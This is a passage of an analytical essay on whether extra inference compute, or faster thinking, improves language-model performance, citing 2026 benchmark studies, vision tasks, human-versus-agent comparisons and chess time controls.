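Language models face a wider variety of tasks, and their curves vary with the task. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the broadest test, on 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It allowed the models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the task, which was 10 to 1,000 times as many as such tests usually allow.

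Scores kept rising well past the usual token limits on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and tests of hacking skill. Extra tokens helped much less on other tests. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably.

At 100 tokens per second, a fairly typical rate for leading models, writing 10 million tokens would take about 28 hours. A model ten times as fast would take under three hours. The real times would be shorter, because the budgets also count text that the model reads. Still, on tasks where scores are still rising at 10 million tokens, a faster model would do better work within a day.

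Some of this gain comes from repeated guesses and feedback rather than from thinking in the ordinary sense. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version of the test they learned after each answer whether it was right. That feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software repairs. A person would also do better with many guesses and accurate feedback than with a single guess.

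McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with many short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Short attempts did relatively well on questions that needed only an answer, and worst on tasks where the model works step by step in a computer environment and builds on its earlier work. Many slow copies can therefore replace one fast mind better on some tasks than on others.

#### Where the gains stop

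Simple questions need only a little reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that scores on multiple-choice questions improved greatly when reasoning was switched on, then reached "a long shallow plateau". At the medium setting, models used only 7% to 20% of their allowed tokens. If a mind already finishes with most of its time left, more speed only lets it finish sooner.

Too much reasoning can lower a score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two fairly small models between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. With 500 tokens, they solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. A fast mind doesn't have to use all its time, so this fall would harm it only if it couldn't tell when to stop.

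*InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested how well AI agents organise scattered information. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Terra lowered its average score by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. But the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, so this is a weak test of extra time. A stronger test combined three complete runs, at three times the cost, and changed the score by at most half a point. Using the right answers to pick the best of the three runs would have raised the score by 4.5 points, so the model had produced somewhat better work but failed to select it.

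*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) looks at a longer job, in which an AI agent tries to improve another AI model. When the target was easy (school arithmetic), the agent made about 90% of its progress in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On the harder AIME problems, about 14 million additional tokens gained one extra problem, which could have been luck. The paper explains that the agent used the extra tokens to polish its initial strategy, which produced "more refinement, not better decisions". If the initial strategy was poor, running this kind of agent faster would only make it finish that strategy sooner.

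### Questions that need eyes

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reasoning helps models with questions that people find easy. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, with tasks such as counting mugs, following arrows and putting words in order. The main score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, so one wrong answer in 16 counts as failure. The table shows how the score changes with the amount of reasoning.

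| Model and change in effort | Questions | Score with less reasoning | Score with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, none to high | all | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low to maximum | all | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low to high | all | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low to high | mathematics and symbols | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low to high | vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

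With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon did better on the visual questions than on the mathematical ones. More reasoning brought its mathematics score close to perfect but raised its vision score by only 3.1 points. If the model misjudges where an arrow points, longer reasoning may simply build on that error. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that longer reasoning often failed to improve answers about images and sometimes made them worse.

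Even where reasoning helped, most of the improvement came from the first part of it. At low effort, Gemini 3.6 Flash improved 78% as much as it did at high effort. Some models, including Gemini 4 Neon, scored about the same at low effort as at the highest setting.

Switching to a better model raised the visual scores far more than extra reasoning did. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on vision and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. The newer model also used fewer reasoning tokens per question across the whole test, about 2,950 compared with 4,670.

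Models can do much worse than people on tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest setting answered 9 of 85 questions correctly (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 evidently didn't fail for lack of time, though newer models may do better.

### People and AI on the same clock

In 2024, the evaluation group METR gave AI agents and human experts equal amounts of time for research-engineering tasks. The agents outperformed the experts under short time limits but fell behind under longer ones. They worked fast but soon stopped improving, while the experts used the additional hours to find better approaches. Speeding up those agents would mostly have given them more working time after their progress had already slowed.

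That result is now two years old, and newer models have far surpassed the agents it describes. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large budgets, which suggests that the agents' curve has become steeper. But their test had no human participants, so it can't show whether people still gain more than agents from a long day.

People and machines have played chess with equal time for decades, and the advantage that people once had in long games disappeared as programs improved. Home computers needed extra time to match the best players in the late 1990s, but a commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* believed that chess and Go programs had since become superhuman at every time limit, except possibly in correspondence games, where players have days for each move. Correspondence experts may use chess programs themselves, so even a human win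 there wouldn't show that people make better use of the time.

Humanity's First Exam gives a rough comparison on easy questions. People worked at their own pace, took about a minute for a typical question, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that remained after checking. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and used an average of 204 reasoning tokens, which would take about two seconds at 100 tokens per second. The model was faster and more accurate than one person, although people answered only one question from each group of four.

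Results differ for work without a single right answer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the output by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task.

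Speed would not fix the faults that Hong describes. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model that stops at its first attempt leaves most of its time unused, and a second attempt helps little if the model can't tell good work from bad. Hong graded finished work and didn't track how it improved hour by hour, so the test can't rule out that different instructions would have helped the models use extra time well.

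### Whether a break appears at human speed

If minds faster than humans were different in kind, performance might jump as a mind passed human speed. None of these curves has such a jump. Houdini 3 gained 136 points from the doubling before it reached the world champion's level, 134 from the doubling that took it past that level, and 115 from the next. People's gains also shrink from blitz to standard chess.

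A jump in performance at exactly human speed would be surprising, because performance in these tests depends on total thinking time, which is speed multiplied by the time allowed. Suppose a problem suddenly becomes solvable after ten minutes of human-equivalent thought. If the deadline is ten minutes, the threshold is at human speed. If it is one minute, the threshold is at ten times human speed, and if it is 100 minutes, the threshold is at a tenth of human speed. The threshold speed therefore depends on the problem and the deadline.

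Enough speed makes some otherwise impossible problems solvable in practice. Gemini 4 Carbon was unreliable on simple symbolic tasks when it reasoned little and almost perfect when it reasoned more. Bostrom might count a large enough gain of this kind as quality superintelligence. But the visual questions, the failed training strategies and Epoch AI's research tasks support Vinge's view that some improvements need a different mind and not just a faster one. These results don't refute Deutsch, because today's models may lack the capacity for understanding that he thinks all people share.

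Tests on people cover only a small range of speedups. A standard game gives a player 30 times as long as a blitz game, so it imitates a thirtyfold speedup for a few hours, though the player's body still tires and their eyes and hands are no faster. No experiment imitates a person who runs at a thousand times human speed for what feels like years and could learn new subjects and discard old plans in that time. Language models can be tested over a far wider range, but a model given a thousand times as many tokens may use them to make more guesses or repeat the same argument, whereas a person given a thousand times as long might have learned something new.
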